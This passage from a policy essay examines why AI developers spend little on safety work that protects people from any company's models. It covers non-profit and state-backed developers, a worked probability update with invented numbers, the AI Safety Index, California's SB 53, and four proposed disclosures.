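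The main flaw is that the government soon intervened at OpenAI too. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before releasing it to the public on 9 July. If OpenAI became more careful in those weeks, it may have been responding to the government rather than to Anthropic's trouble. Anthropic's rivals may also have expected it to be back soon, which would have given them little reason to relax.

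### Developers without outside shareholders

If investors' demands are the main obstacle, developers without outside investors should do more broad safety work, relative to their size, than developers with them. Several developers without outside investors do a fair amount, nearly all of it research.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models together with their training data and code. In 2024 its researchers released WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful requests and answers and can work alongside any developer's model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with the UK's AISI on *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million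 tokens (word fragments). Filtering the data this way could make it harder to strip the safeguards from open models, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

State-backed developers vary in how much broad safety work they do. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory tested several companies' models for abilities such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons and copying themselves. Publicizing the dangers of other companies' models is clearly broad safety work. In Switzerland, the public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained their Apertus models on a public supercomputer and released them in September 2025. Their best-known precautions concern their own training data, such as honoring website owners' opt-outs and filtering out personal information.

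DeepSeek is a counterexample to the explanation that pressure from outside investors keeps developers from investing in safety. Its founder's hedge fund paid for its early growth without outside investors, yet the Future of Life Institute found no technical safety papers from the company from 2023 to May 2026. But DeepSeek has released intermediate versions of its models from partway through training, which help outsiders study how a model develops. The case also doesn't rule out the profit motive, because DeepSeek is still a for-profit company and an owner can want profit as much as any shareholder.

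The best-known safety work of all these organisations is research and software, not funding for things like a hospital's backups. This fits the internal roles explanation, since AI researchers do what they are trained and hired to do, whoever owns the organisation. It fits a shortage of money equally well. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million, about as much as Anthropic spent on computing every two and a half days in the second quarter of 2026. A fair comparison would need each organisation's spending on broad safety work as a share of its budget, but none of them reports this in a comparable form.

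The main flaw in this comparison is that these non-profits and universities are well behind the leading developers, so they have fewer new dangers to warn anyone about and less reason to fear a rival. No non-profit without investors trains models as capable as Claude or GPT-6, perhaps because only organisations that promise a return can raise enough money. OpenAI started as a non-profit and took on investors because it couldn't raise enough without them. If size and outside investment always occur together, no comparison of existing developers can fully separate their effects.

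### One update with invented numbers

Evidence should shift confidence between the explanations by a measurable amount. Suppose that profit, internal roles and competition each start with a probability of one third. A developer then goes public, and the fraction of its computing used for safety falls, although nobody has reorganised the safety teams. Each explanation's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by the chance of seeing this evidence if that explanation is right, divided by the sum of those products for all three explanations.

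| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of this evidence if it is right | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 33% | 0.6 | 0.200 | 55% |
| Internal roles | 33% | 0.2 | 0.067 | 18% |
| Competition | 33% | 0.3 | 0.100 | 27% |

The profit explanation is now the most likely, but it still has a 45% chance of being wrong. The internal-roles explanation remains possible because a safety team can lose influence without a formal reorganisation, for instance when the person protecting it falls out with the chief executive.

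The result depends heavily on the invented probabilities. If the profit explanation gave the fall a probability of 0.4, profit would end at 44%. If we instead added purpose and "someone else's job" to the list, started all five explanations equal, and assumed that the two additions each gave the fall a probability of 0.2, profit would end at 40%.

A second observation can change which explanation is most likely. Suppose the closest rival then falls a year behind and safety's share of computing recovers. If this has a probability of 0.2 under both the profit and internal-roles explanations and 0.6 under competition, the updated probabilities are 35% for profit, 12% for roles and 53% for competition. This assumes that, under each explanation, the first observation doesn't affect the probability of the second.

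### When one cause works through another

One explanation can be part of another, but the update treats them as rivals. Suppose investors ask for higher profits in January, executives merge the safety team into a product group in April, and the team's new manager drops a hospital project in July. Profit explains the merger, which in turn explains why the project ended. Both explanations are true, so splitting 100% probability between "profit" and "roles" is misleading.

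If the merger was an innocent mistake, giving the project a new manager and budget should fix the problem. But if investors' pressure caused the merger, the project will probably lose the new budget to the same pressure.

Dates can rule out some explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect. If the hospital project had already lost its funding in February, the April merger didn't end it. Kahn's sources disagreed about whether OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power from the start, which a dated record would settle. Dates can also mislead, since managers who plan to close a team may cut its resources first.

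Internal documents can show what people were thinking. A manager who refuses a request because a rival is about to launch provides evidence for the competition explanation, while one who writes that another department should handle it provides evidence for the roles explanation. Ordinary messages written at the time are the best evidence, because managers who expect lawyers to read a memo are likely to give respectable reasons.

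Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such documents, because discovery in American civil cases lets each side demand relevant papers from the other. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with tobacco companies required them to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public, and historians have used these to work out what the companies knew and when. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already made some of the founders' private emails public.

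The states' lawsuits against OpenAI could do the same for safety budgets. Hashim and Irwin report that the eight states that sued in October based their claims on New Mexico's case against Meta, which concerned harm to children, so the states' lawyers will want documents about ChatGPT and teenagers. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is more promising, since the victim wasn't a customer, but it is still about OpenAI's own agents. Lawyers in either case have little reason to ask about a rejected plan to help hospitals. If the parties settle early, the documents may stay secret, unless the states follow Minnesota and make publication a condition of the settlement.

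### What the AI Safety Index records

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its Index is the broadest regular comparison of developers' safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, which cover practices such as testing for dangerous abilities, protecting whistleblowers and publishing safety plans. Seven independent experts graded the companies in six areas, and Anthropic came first with a C+.

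The only indicator that comes close to measuring help for outsiders covers support for outside safety research. It records that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI set up, and that Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers for four months at a time. It also lists a Google DeepMind fund worth $5 million to $15 million a year, although the source for this is a third-party directory of grants. The institute found no such fund at Meta or xAI. None of the 37 indicators covers repairing software, protecting hospitals or preparing for outbreaks.

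This indicator also has little effect on the final grade. It is one of four indicators in its area and would make up about 4% of the total if the experts weighted them all equally. A developer that improved from the worst mark to the best would gain 0.18 points, less than half the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Together with the indicators for published safety research, policy work and incident reporting, it would make up about 12%. Another 3% depends on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. The experts could choose other weights, so these shares are only a guide.

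The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it can't check their claims. Its survey asked how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and even that was for a team working on product safety.

### What the law makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. A risk counts as catastrophic if the developer's own model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer can therefore obey the law without disclosing whether it has spent anything to protect people from other companies' models. It also doesn't have to disclose its safety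 budget or how many safety staff it has.

Two of the law's provisions would help establish timing. A large developer that makes a material change to its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it blacks out part of a document, it must keep the full text for five years, and a court might order it to hand over that text.

Other provisions keep useful evidence from the public. Developers send a state emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the office keeps them confidential. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed these assessments from public view and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

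The threshold for reporting an accident is also high. The definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, so it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which isn't known to have hurt anyone. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that thresholds like this are one reason counts of AI incidents are severe underestimates.

The law also leaves out most developers without outside shareholders. Its main duties apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a sixteenth of the threshold.

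New York's RAISE Act will require similar documents from January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act closely follows California's law but adds disclosures about ownership, which should make it easier to tell when a developer changed owners. Illinois lawmakers have approved a bill that requires yearly outside audits, a first among American states, according to Duball and White, in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. An auditor with access to a developer's accounts could measure its broad safety work, but only if lawmakers made that part of the audit.

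### Four disclosures that would help

A few additions to these rules would make most of the comparisons possible:

- Yearly spending on work that protects people whichever company's model causes the harm. Cash, credits at their cost to the developer, computing and staff time should appear separately, so that a discount on a product doesn't look like a donation.
- A dated record of who controls that budget, whom they report to and how much computing they received each quarter. This would show whether a cut came before or after a reorganisation.
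- The number and cost of proposals for broad safety work that the company refused, with the main reason for each refusal.
- The company's position on public budgets for resilience and on taxes to pay for them, with the amount it spent on lobbying for or against each.

Developers could reasonably object that publishing their computing figures would help rivals. Releasing the figures a year late, as percentages, would remove most of that problem. Companies would also be tempted to relabel ordinary product work as help for outsiders, so an auditor should check each item.

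The list of refused proposals would be the most informative of the four because it comes closest to showing resistance itself, but it would also be the easiest to evade. A company that had to publish its refusals might stop asking staff to put their ideas in writing. It would be better if an auditor read the proposals in confidence, interviewed the people who made them and published only the totals.
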